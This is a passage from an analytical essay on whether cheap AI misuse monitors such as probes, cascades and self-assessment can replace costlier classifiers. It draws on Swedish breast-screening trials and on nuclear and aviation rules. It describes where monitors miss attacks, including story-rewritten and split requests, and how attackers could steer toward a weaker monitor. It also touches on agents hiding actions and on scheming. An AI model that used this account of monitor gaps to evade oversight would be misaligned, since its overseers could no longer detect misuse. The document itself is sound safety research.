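At this threshold the probe did worse than Flash on every kind of attack except known jailbreaks, where the two were nearly level. Its tie on short requests and its advantage on long inputs both disappeared. The false alarm rates still don't match perfectly, because the probe raised far fewer false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. A developer most concerned about wrongly refusing security professionals would count that in the probe's favor. For ordinary traffic, though, this is the closest the paper comes to comparing detection at the same false alarm rate, and Flash clearly did better.

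The paper's error bars also can't show whether the two checks are equivalent, because they measure different things for each. A probe's error bars show how much its result might change if the researchers trained another 100 versions and picked the best. Flash's show how much its result might change with another sample of test prompts. The probe's result would also change with another sample, but its error bars leave this out. The two sets of bars therefore aren't enough to calculate the uncertainty in the difference, and overlap between them wouldn't establish equivalence anyway.

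The researchers tested their probe designs against each other and found no significant difference among the best three. They took this to suggest that the designs had converged to similar performance, but a non-significant difference can't show that. One of the three, a design from AlphaEvolve, missed 28% of the requests rewritten as stories, while the selected probe missed 42%. On known jailbreaks, the AlphaEvolve design missed 11% and the selected probe missed 2%.

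### Google's cascade

The researchers also tested a two-threshold cascade, in which the probe decides the prompts it scores lowest and highest and Flash reads the rest. Their procedure for choosing the thresholds starts with Flash reading every prompt, then hands prompts to the probe from either end of its score range. At each step, it picks the end that adds less error per Flash call saved.

Moving the first prompts from Flash to the probe can reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. The researchers report that the best cascade had a lower weighted error than either check alone while sending 8% of prompts to Flash, though an appendix gives that share as about 3%. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

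This result is more promising than the comparison of the two checks, but less certain. The researchers warn that most of the operating points have overlapping confidence intervals, so the ranking should be treated with caution. Their error bars for the cascade also assume that its error is a simple mix of the two checks' overall error rates. Those rates may not apply, because the prompts sent to Flash are not typical but the hardest ones for the probe to classify.

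The larger gap in the evidence is that the researchers report the cascade's weighted error but not its miss rate for each kind of attack. The probe alone missed 42% of the requests rewritten as stories. Flash can catch some of these in the cascade, but only those the probe scored as uncertain. If the probe confidently cleared most of them, the cascade would miss them too, and the weighted error would barely change.

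Google used these findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini. The researchers estimated that running a language model of similar ability on every request could double the cost of the service, so the realistic alternative for much of that traffic may have been no second check. In that case the probe only has to be better than nothing, and it easily is. The evidence gives much weaker support for switching off a prompted monitor that already checks all traffic.

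### High-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* covers a different task, recognising conversations where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as those about medical treatment. The researchers trained probes on conversations written by OpenAI's GPT-4o model and tested them on 6,461 conversations, half of them high-stakes, from six other datasets. They compared the probes with language models of several sizes, some prompted and some fine-tuned (trained further) for the task.

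The claim that the probes are comparable to "medium-sized" monitors depends partly on which monitors one picks. The largest prompted models beat the probes even on the area under the ROC curve, so a tie with a medium-sized monitor is little evidence that the probes can replace one of those large models.

At a 1% false alarm rate, the best language model detected 55% of high-stakes conversations and the best probe detected 43%, a difference of 12 points. If these figures are equally weighted averages across the six datasets, the 95% interval for the difference is about 8 to 16 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because a 1% false alarm rate is hard to set on small datasets. The smallest has 86 test conversations, of which 43 are low-stakes. One false alarm among those 43 is a rate of 2.3%, so a 1% limit allows none.

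The researchers based the probes' error bars on three training runs. They gave the prompted models no error bars, because a prompted model returns the same answer every time it reads the same conversation. This overlooks the fact that a different sample of conversations would have given the prompted models different scores.

GPT-4o also supplied the reference labels. It rated the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped conversations rated 4 to 7 or labelled with low confidence. People who labelled part of the data mostly agreed with GPT-4o. But removing the borderline cases makes the test easier than real traffic, and two checks usually look more alike on easy cases. The labels may also favor the probes over the prompted models, because only the probes had learned GPT-4o's standard for high stakes from training data.

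Some of the missing hard cases appear in a small set of prompts the researchers wrote by hand. The probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed the word "emergency". It could also miss harmful requests phrased in ethical language, such as prompts in favor of "responsible money laundering".

The probes improved considerably when the researchers added training examples from the same datasets as the test. As few as 32 examples helped, and with more examples the probes outperformed prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest language model in the comparison. This is useful for a developer who can label some of its own traffic. The researchers list as a limitation that they didn't give the language models the same extra training, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of monitor.

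Their cascade sent the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median to a language model, then averaged the two scores. It usually beat both the probe and the language model used alone. With one fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters, sending 40% of conversations worked as well as running the model on all of them. With Llama-3.3-70B, the cascade nearly matched the model alone while using much less computation.

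The rule for choosing conversations would need to change before anyone used this cascade on real traffic. In a test set where half the cases are high-stakes, a score near the median suggests uncertainty. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the median conversation is plainly harmless and the uncertain ones score close to the top, so the same rule would use the costly check on plainly harmless conversations.

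### Anthropic's classifiers and human attackers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whole safeguards by paying people to break them. The safeguards protect Anthropic's Claude models from jailbreaks seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers got past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having Claude answer in riddles and code words.

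The team's first solution was an exchange classifier, a language model that reads the output together with the input, but it cost 50% more than the old system. The team then built two cheaper versions. One is a cascade of two language models. In the other, which the company calls production-grade, a probe reads everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a language model, and the system then combines the two scores.

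The attackers tried to get answers to eight questions. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts (95% interval) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
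| Previous system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.2) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1 to 3.2) | 0.038% |
| Two-model cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.1) | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01 to 2.8) | 0.050% |

This design has a great advantage over a fixed set of transcripts because people attacked each system directly and could adapt to it. It also measures whether attacks succeed, which matters more than whether a check agrees with a label. Cunningham and colleagues describe the production-grade system as the most robust they evaluated, and it has the lowest rate.

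The counts are too small to support that ranking. The production-grade system had one high-risk vulnerability, and the exchange classifier, which costs about 40 times as much, had two. Adjusted for the number of attempts, the production-grade system's rate was 0.57 times the exchange classifier's. The 95% interval for this ratio runs from 0.01 to 11, so the production-grade system could be far safer or could let through serious attacks at 11 times the rate.

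The comparison with the previous system is more informative, because that system had 13 vulnerabilities. The interval for the ratio has an upper limit of about 1.8, so the production-grade system would pass a non-inferiority test with a ratio margin of 2. It has not been shown to be superior, since a ratio of 1 is well inside the interval, but non-inferiority would be a valuable result for a system that costs a thirtieth as much.

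These calculations treat every attempt as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. One skilled attacker may make thousands of related attempts, so the number of people and the hours they spent matter more than the number of messages. The team also changed the questions and the payments between some tests, and the systems protected different Claude models. Part of any difference in results could come from these changes, although the team argues that the classifiers matter more than the model behind them.

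Proving more would take much more testing. If a cheap system and a costly one were equally good, testers would need to find about 26 high-risk vulnerabilities in each to have an 80% chance of showing that the cheap one allows less than twice as many. At the exchange classifier's rate, that would take nearly 3 million attempts against each system. The production-grade test took about 1,700 hours for 198,000 attempts, so this one would take roughly 25,000 hours per system.

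Some other results don't depend on these small counts. Four attacks on the previous system got it to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model, and attackers needed an average of 27 hours to find one. Nobody found such an attack on the production-grade system. Nobody in the paid program found one for the two-model cascade either, but experts outside the program later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. That should lower confidence in the production-grade result, because one group may find an attack that another missed.

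The refusal rates are more precise than the robustness figures because they come from real traffic. The production-grade system refused 0.050% of requests, which is lower than the previous system's rate but about a third higher than the exchange classifier's 0.038%, or about 120 more refusals per million requests. The large saving probably justifies this increase, but a developer would need to set a margin for refusals too.

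The paper also compares a probe with language-model classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, with every check set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. The Gemini paper has no such matched comparison. The probe did better than the smaller of two classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, which the team built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions, so matching the refusal rates on ordinary conversations didn't make them equal on scientific ones.

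That comparison is less demanding than it looks, for two reasons. The recorded attacks were aimed at other safeguards, so the attackers had no reason to look for weaknesses specific to the probe. The probe was also trained partly on a larger classifier's verdicts, although a separate grading process decided which test responses were harmful.

The strongest argument for the combined system is that the probe and the classifiers make different mistakes. The larger classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. Averaging the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers. The team chose the averaging weights on the test set, which slightly inflates the results for every combination, but equal weights did almost as well.

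In the finished system, the probe alone decides on about 94.5% of traffic, and the more expensive classifier adds a second opinion on the other 5.5%. The most important evidence for such a cascade is the share of real attacks that the probe fails to pass on to the classifier.

### Agreement with a stronger classifier

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, in which Anthropic has Claude review its own conversations. After each response, software adds a short instruction that asks Claude to state whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more tokens.

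Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 and compared its flags with those of a stronger prompted classifier. At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations the classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The classifier also makes mistakes, so the 78% is a measure of agreement, not a detection rate.

Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 700 of them along with 300 harmless ones. Its detection rate is then 70%. If self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000 conversations the classifier flagged, that gives the published agreement of 78%.

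| | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught by both checks | 480 | 700 |
| Harmless conversations flagged by both | 300 | 80 |
| Harmful conversations caught only by self-assessment | 0 | 300 |
| Self-assessment's detection rate | 48% | 100% |

In the worst case, self-assessment repeats all of the classifier's false alarms and adds no flags of its own, so its detection rate is 22 points below the classifier's. In the best case, it ignores most of the false alarms and finds every harmful conversation the classifier missed. The truth is presumably between these extremes, but the agreement figure alone doesn't show where.

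If the classifier's verdicts also define which conversations are harmless, some of the false positives could be harmful conversations that only self-assessment caught. This probably happens sometimes, because Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not found.

The 94% figure is more encouraging because it covers the most urgent cases. Self-assessment still let through 6% of the conversations that the stronger classifier would have sent to the front of the queue. If all of those are real attacks, a developer with a margin of 5 points could not replace the classifier with self-assessment.

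Anthropic uses self-assessment as an additional layer, not a replacement, and has also used the results to improve its other classifiers. An added layer can't lower the detection rate as long as the existing layers stay in place, so a developer doesn't need to show non-inferiority. The layer's value depends on how many harmful conversations it catches that every other layer misses, compared with the extra alarms it raises. Even a check with a detection rate of 20% could be worth running if the other layers missed the conversations it caught.

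The figures would have to be interpreted differently if Anthropic later wanted to save money by turning off the stronger classifier. Before doing so, it would need people to label a sample of the conversations on which the two checks disagree, including those that only self-assessment flagged. It would also need attackers to try to fool Claude and its self-assessment at once. The same model answers the user and then judges the conversation, so a trick that persuades it to help may also fool its self-assessment.

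### Comparisons that declare a margin

A few studies do use the tests that these comparisons lack. SafeStart (November 2026) set a non-inferiority rule with a margin of 3 points before testing. A June 2026 study of safety classifiers counted how many models were equivalent, but the count changed with the margin, so the two need to be reported together.

Singh's audit of compressed language models found that none of 16 equivalence claims had a margin set in advance, which suggests that setting one is unusual. Equivalence should be easy to test for compressed models, since the developer can run both versions on the same questions and the answers are either right or wrong. Monitors are harder to compare because the harms they look for are rarer, the labels are less certain and opponents adapt. Their developers therefore have more reason to declare a margin and more difficulty meeting it.

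The evidence published so far supports using a probe as the first stage of a cascade, or as an added layer where running a language model on everything would be too expensive. It doesn't support replacing a capable prompted monitor with a probe for every kind of attack. In Google's test, the probe did much worse on multi-turn conversations and on requests rewritten as stories, and attackers can use either method.

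Google is also well placed to run a proper test because it already has labelled attacks of several kinds, both checks' verdicts on the same prompts, and weak probes that should fail it. It would need to declare a margin for each kind of attack, set the probe's threshold to match Flash's false alarm rate, and publish how many attacks each check caught that the other missed. It would also need to report these counts for the cascade as a whole, because that arrangement is the most likely to pass.

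## A completed case: AI in place of a second radiologist in breast screening

Breast screening researchers have tested a cheaper safety check against a costly one at full scale, then followed the women screened for two years to see what each check had missed. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), because one sometimes sees a cancer that the other overlooks. Radiologists are scarce, so hospitals want AI to take over part of this work, as long as this doesn't lead to more missed cancers. The costly check here is reading by two radiologists, and the cheaper one uses AI and fewer radiologist readings.

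Two Swedish trials began in April 2021, each with a non-inferiority margin declared in advance. In one, the AI and the radiologists read the same women's images. The other randomly assigned each woman to one of the two checks.

### ScreenTrustCAD: the same images for every reader

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the paired trial, ScreenTrustCAD, which covered 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system from the company Lunit read each woman's images without seeing one another's verdicts. If any of the three flagged something, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. A biopsy then settled whether a suspicious finding was cancer. Because all three verdicts were recorded, the researchers could work out which cancers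 any combination of readers would have found.

To pass, one radiologist plus AI had to find less than 15% fewer cancers than two radiologists.

| Readers | Cancers found | Ratio to two radiologists (95% interval) | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | | 1,629 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09) | 1,556 |
| AI alone | 246 | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) | 861 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1.08 (1.04 to 1.11) | 1,716 |

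One radiologist plus AI was clearly non-inferior, because its lower limit was 1.00, far above the 0.85 that the margin allowed. AI alone was also non-inferior, although radiologists still discussed every case it flagged. Replacing one radiologist with AI halves the number of initial readings, saving 100,000 per 100,000 women, but adds 1,562 discussions.

Two radiologists missed 19 cancers that only the AI flagged, and one radiologist plus AI missed 8 that only the second radiologist flagged. Dembrower and colleagues also call one radiologist plus AI superior, with a p-value of 0.017, but that figure matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test on 19 and 8 gives about 0.03 by the usual approximation and just over 0.05 by exact calculation, so the evidence for superiority is borderline.

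Those 8 cancers also show the effect of dropping the second radiologist once the hospital has the AI. One radiologist with AI found 11 more cancers than two radiologists without it, but 8 fewer (3%) than the 269 found by two radiologists with AI. A developer who adds a probe and switches off a prompted monitor on the same day could report a similar net gain without noticing the detections lost by switching off the monitor.

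### What the paired design can and cannot establish

Pairing made the trial very efficient because the two arrangements agreed on all but 27 of the 269 cancers. If the researchers had found 261 and 250 cancers in two separate groups of women, the interval would have run from about 0.88 to 1.24. Matching the paired trial's precision with separate groups would have taken around 2 million women.

The table omits any cancer that all three readers missed, because nobody does a biopsy on a woman whom no reader flagged. The ratios of detection rates are still right, but the rates themselves are unknown. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, which is 87% of 289 if all three readers missed 20, or 68% of 369 if all three missed 100. The same problem arises when people label only the conversations that at least one monitor flags.

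Waiting for missed cancers to appear would give a better estimate of those rates, but it wouldn't show which arrangement leads to fewer missed cancers, because all three readers checked every woman's mammogram. Doctors investigated the 19 cancers that only the AI flagged, so nobody can know how many would have grown and caused symptoms if two radiologists had worked alone.

Another complication was that the radiologists in the discussions could see the AI's findings and knew when neither colleague had flagged the case. They recalled a smaller share of the cases flagged by AI. Dembrower and colleagues think this knowledge made the radiologists too ready to dismiss the AI's flags, so that the trial probably underestimated the AI. A monitoring team could avoid the problem by hiding from its reviewers which check raised each alarm.

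### MASAI: counting the cancers that appear later

The other trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to reading by two radiologists without AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. An AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious spots on the riskier examinations.

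The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The margin allowed at most 20% more interval cancers with AI. Because this result would take years, the researchers added a safety test after 80,000 women. They could stop the trial if AI-supported screening was finding as few as 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. It was finding 6.1 per 1,000, so they continued.

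*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the main result.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
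|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists' workload fell by 44%. The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below the margin of 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior.

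Randomisation let the researchers compare rates of interval cancer, the harm that matters, because each group had only one kind of screening. The results also reflected how radiologists behave when they know that an AI has scored the image and that they may be the only person to look at it. But in nearly five years of work with more than 100,000 women, the trial recorded only 175 interval cancers.

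In the trial, the AI both chose who needed a second reader and helped the first reader, so the results can't show how much each use contributed. Every mammogram still had at least one human reader, and Gommers says in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

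### How close MASAI came to failing

If the AI group had had 84 interval cancers instead of 82, the upper limit would have been about 1.21, and the trial would not have shown non-inferiority. If both groups had had 93, the upper limit would have been 1.33, and the trial would have failed even though the two kinds of screening had done equally well.

Lång and colleagues expected a trial of 100,000 women to have at least 80% power. At the interval cancer rate they later observed, and with a 95% interval, it would have that power only if AI cut interval cancers by nearly a quarter. If AI made no difference, a trial of this size would pass about one time in four, and 80% power would require more than half a million women.

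The trial passed narrowly, but the result still counts. The researchers set the rule beforehand, and the 20% limit is about two standard errors above the estimate. With a 90% interval, the upper limit would have been 1.13. But the conclusion depends heavily on the margin, and the trial would have failed with a 15% margin and the same 95% interval.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives an absolute difference ranging from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. At worst, AI-supported screening would lead to 28 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, while avoiding about 92,000 readings.

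The result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although much of the publicity suggested it does. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", and the press release that ecancer published describes a 12% reduction. That is the best estimate, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The published p-value of 0.41 comes from the ordinary test for a difference, which found no statistically significant one. An expert panel also calls the reduction nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

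### Interval cancers are not all misses

An interval cancer can also be a new, fast-growing tumour that no reader could have seen. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20 to 30% of interval cancers looked highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine 119 cases from a Swiss programme. The radiologists saw no sign of cancer in 82 of the cases (69%), even in hindsight.

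Tumours that neither check could have caught make the two checks look more alike. Suppose that about 28 (30%) of the 93 interval cancers in the group without AI were visible at screening but missed. The margin allowed 20% more interval cancers, or about 19. If all 19 had also been visible at screening, AI-supported screening would have missed two-thirds more visible cancers and still been within the margin.

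The true dilution may be smaller, because some early signs are faint rather than absent. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 interval cancers after three-dimensional mammography, radiologists judged that 17% had been plainly missed and 41% had not been visible. The rest had shown minimal signs, some of which an AI might detect. A large hidden loss also seems unlikely given that AI-supported screening found 76 additional cancers.

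### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that some of those 76 cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused illness and finding them leads to needless treatment. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 76 more at screening and only 11 fewer afterwards, or 65 more overall. Those 65 could be tumours that would otherwise have appeared after more than two years or never, and part of the difference could be chance.

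Hernström and colleagues reply that 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive, meaning that they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which had not. The lowest-grade cancers of the main in situ type, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. The European panel also considers the additional cancers a real benefit. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100, and nine of the additional in situ cancers were of intermediate grade. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Later screening rounds should help show whether the additional cancers were overdiagnosed, because women whose cancers AI found early should have fewer left to find.

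This also affects the last row of the MASAI table. Overdiagnosed cancers count as successes, so finding them raises the share of cancers detected at screening but prevents no harm. A monitor that flags many trivial rule violations can raise its detection rate in the same way.

Both margins are also open to question. Lång and colleagues explain theirs only as a balance between workload and interval cancers. Dembrower and colleagues chose 15% because the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had been found to be 15% less sensitive than the most sensitive quarter. That is a real benchmark, since women already face this variation, but it describes individual radiologists. The trial applied it to pairs, which are used so that one reader can make up for the other's weakness. A British study of Google's system, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer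 screening*, used a margin of 5%.

Several critics doubt that the MASAI result applies elsewhere. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Its authors acknowledge these limits, and the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez repeats them in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). Hall (2026) interviewed three American radiologists for *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*. Amy Patel noted that American mammograms usually have a single reader, so AI has no second reader to replace. Wendie Berg answered part of the criticism by saying that other researchers had validated Transpara widely across populations and machines, but added that one round of screening can't show whether the benefits will last.

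Pooling the trials doesn't settle the matter. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, combines these two with a Korean study and gets a detection ratio of 1.13, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.55. The reviewers advise against using that figure because the three trials were designed to answer different questions.

The software changes as well. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers. Lång and colleagues stored the trial's mammograms so that they can run later versions on them. A threshold can also give different results in live use than it did on old images. Dembrower and colleagues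 set theirs on old images to find 2% more cancers, but the gain in live use was at least twice that. The British researchers also had to recalibrate theirs when they moved to live use.

Hospitals are already adopting AI, although these questions remain unsettled. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports that the ScreenTrustCAD hospital has replaced one of its two readers with AI, and Lund University says many Swedish regions have begun using AI-supported screening.

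### What carries over to AI monitors

The paired design carries over easily to monitors, and it works better for them than for mammograms because a developer can include transcripts already known to be harmful. If every check misses one of these, it still counts as a miss. The reference labels are less reliable, though, because two careful people may disagree about whether a request was harmful, while a biopsy usually settles whether a woman has cancer.

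The randomised design is much harder to copy. MASAI could count missed cancers because an untreated tumour tends to grow until someone notices it, and Sweden's cancer registry then records the diagnosis. No similar registry exists for misuse that a safety check misses. A person who gets help with an attack may never carry it out, or may succeed without anyone tracing the attack to the conversation.

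The required sample also grows quickly. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor misses 10% of those, a developer would need 17.5 million conversations to produce 175 misses, the number of interval cancers in MASAI. If only one miss in 100 were discovered, the developer would need 1.75 billion conversations to find that many. A busy service might handle that volume, but the count would be biased if the cheap check tended to miss subtler attacks, which are less likely to be discovered.

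An attacker could exploit a similar trial of AI monitors by using several accounts to find the group with the weaker monitor, then sending every attack there. MASAI didn't face this problem because tumours don't adapt to whoever reads the scan, and the women neither chose their group nor knew which one they were in. A developer may well also replace both the monitor and the model it watches long before a five-year trial ends.

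The closest match to MASAI would probably be a trial on a company's own coding agents. If an agent deletes files or breaks a system, someone in the company will often notice within days. The company could randomly assign agent sessions to the cheap check or the costly one and count the damage discovered afterwards. The count would still leave out any agent that successfully hid its actions.

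## What should be required before and after a replacement

A developer with a good comparison of two monitors still has to decide whether the evidence is enough to switch. A fixed rule would help, because the people deciding usually benefit from the saving. Anthropic has published a commitment that comes close to such a rule, and regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines have long had rules for similar changes.

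### What Anthropic has committed to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, commits the company to keeping classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" to prevent people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic may change the details as long as the protections stay at least as robust, so it can switch to a cheaper classifier, but it has to compare the new one with the initial classifiers as a fixed baseline.

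The main text of the policy gives no margin for this comparison and no test to settle it. Read literally, "at least as robust" means a margin of zero, which a classifier can meet only by being shown to be superior. A looser reading requires choosing a margin. On the figures from Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's cheap production-grade system would count as equally robust with a ratio margin of 2 but not 1.5.

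The commitment is weaker for other safeguards. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and commits to either follow the practices described there or report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. A cheaper monitor could therefore be in use for months before outsiders learn of it. Anthropic also says it should make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in some cases, such as when the report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information.

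In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic argues that nobody can yet confidently quantify the risk of AI-assisted weapons. It therefore adopts a largely qualitative standard of identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them.

The same document describes a gap in evidence that any replacement could create. Anthropic had invited the public to attack an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. Anthropic then deployed smaller classifiers, which it had tuned to raise fewer false alarms. Although it tested release candidates of the new system, it acknowledges that there is "no guarantee" that the deployed classifiers are as robust as the earlier ones. Anyone who uses the deployed classifiers as the benchmark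 for later ones therefore won't know precisely how robust that benchmark is.

Anthropic came closer to a declared comparison when it set out to automate red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own safeguards to find weaknesses. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal from February 2026 of building an internal method that "matches or exceeds" the collective ability of everyone in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic said in advance that the test would be whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate." In October it declared the goal met, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. Naming the comparator and the outcome beforehand is good practice, but "more substantial" leaves a lot of room for judgment, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

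The wording of such policies matters outside the companies that write them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and that these served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The frameworks are still changing. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that goes beyond its current one.

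### Rules in nuclear power, aviation and medicine

American nuclear plants make thousands of small changes to equipment and procedures, and the regulator can't review them all. Under the rule 10 CFR 50.59, the operator evaluates each change in writing and may go ahead without the regulator's approval unless the change meets one of eight criteria. Most of the criteria concern known accidents and malfunctions. The operator needs approval, for example, if a change would cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident happens or how much harm it does.

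Two of the other criteria would be useful for monitors. The first requires the operator to get approval for a change that could cause a *different type* of accident from those already analysed, even if it is unlikely. A probe that replaces a prompted model may fail in ways the old check never did, such as confidently clearing attacks in a style absent from its training data. The second requires approval to depart from the established method of evaluating safety. A developer who switches to a cheaper monitor and an easier test set in the same month has changed both the safeguard and the way it is evaluated.

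The nuclear rule's weak point for AI developers is the word "minimal". A nuclear operator can judge whether a change is minimal against a detailed safety analysis that the regulator has already reviewed. A developer without such an analysis could call almost any change minimal and approve it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration can certify an aircraft design that doesn't meet a particular safety requirement if other features provide an equivalent level of safety. The manufacturer has to identify the unmet requirement and the features that make up for it, and the regulator decides whether they are sufficient. An AI developer could similarly argue that a cheaper check makes up for detecting less in each transcript by covering five times as many. The developer would have to disclose the reduced detection, and would lose the exception if it later cut the number of transcripts checked.

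The third precedent concerns biosimilars, which are close copies of medicines made by living cells. In March 2026 the European Medicines Agency decided to ask for fewer efficacy trials of biosimilars when laboratory evidence of similarity is strong. Laboratory tests can often reveal small differences between two molecules that a trial in patients is too imprecise to detect, so the trial adds little.

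The same reasoning applies to a monitor that is a compressed copy of another. The loss in detection can't be larger than the share of harmful transcripts on which the two checks disagree. If the copy and the original give the same verdict on all of 150 independently chosen harmful transcripts, then by the rule of three they disagree on less than about 2% of such transcripts, so the loss in detection is below about 2 points. A test of two unrelated checks that disagree on 10% of cases would need about 1,546 transcripts to support the same claim. The developer has to test how often the copy agrees with the original, because some of the compressed models that Singh examined disagreed with their originals on a quarter of the questions.

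### A declared margin or an absolute safety case

People from medicine would ask for a margin declared in advance and a test based on outcomes. The main advantage of this approach is that a developer can carry it out now, without estimating how many people want to build a weapon or how much damage they would do. The result is also hard to dispute afterwards, because everyone knew the pass mark beforehand.

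The main criticism is that a cheap check can match a costly one that is itself inadequate. Suppose there are 1,000 serious attempts at misuse a year, the other safeguards let through 10% of what the monitor misses, and the developer can tolerate at most 10 successful attacks a year. If the costly check detects 40% of attempts and the cheap one 38%, the cheap one will pass a large enough test that allows it to be up to 3 percentage points worse. But 62 attacks a year would succeed with the cheap check and 60 with the costly one, both well above the limit of 10.

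A relative test can also be too strict. If the costly check detects 98% of attempts and the cheap one 93%, about 2 attacks a year succeed under the costly check and 7 under the cheap one. The cheap check fails a relative test with a margin of 2 points, although 7 attacks a year is within the tolerable 10.

Critics of relative comparison therefore want a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the whole arrangement is safe enough. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, takes this approach to scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer must be able to make confidently:

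- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
- Monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

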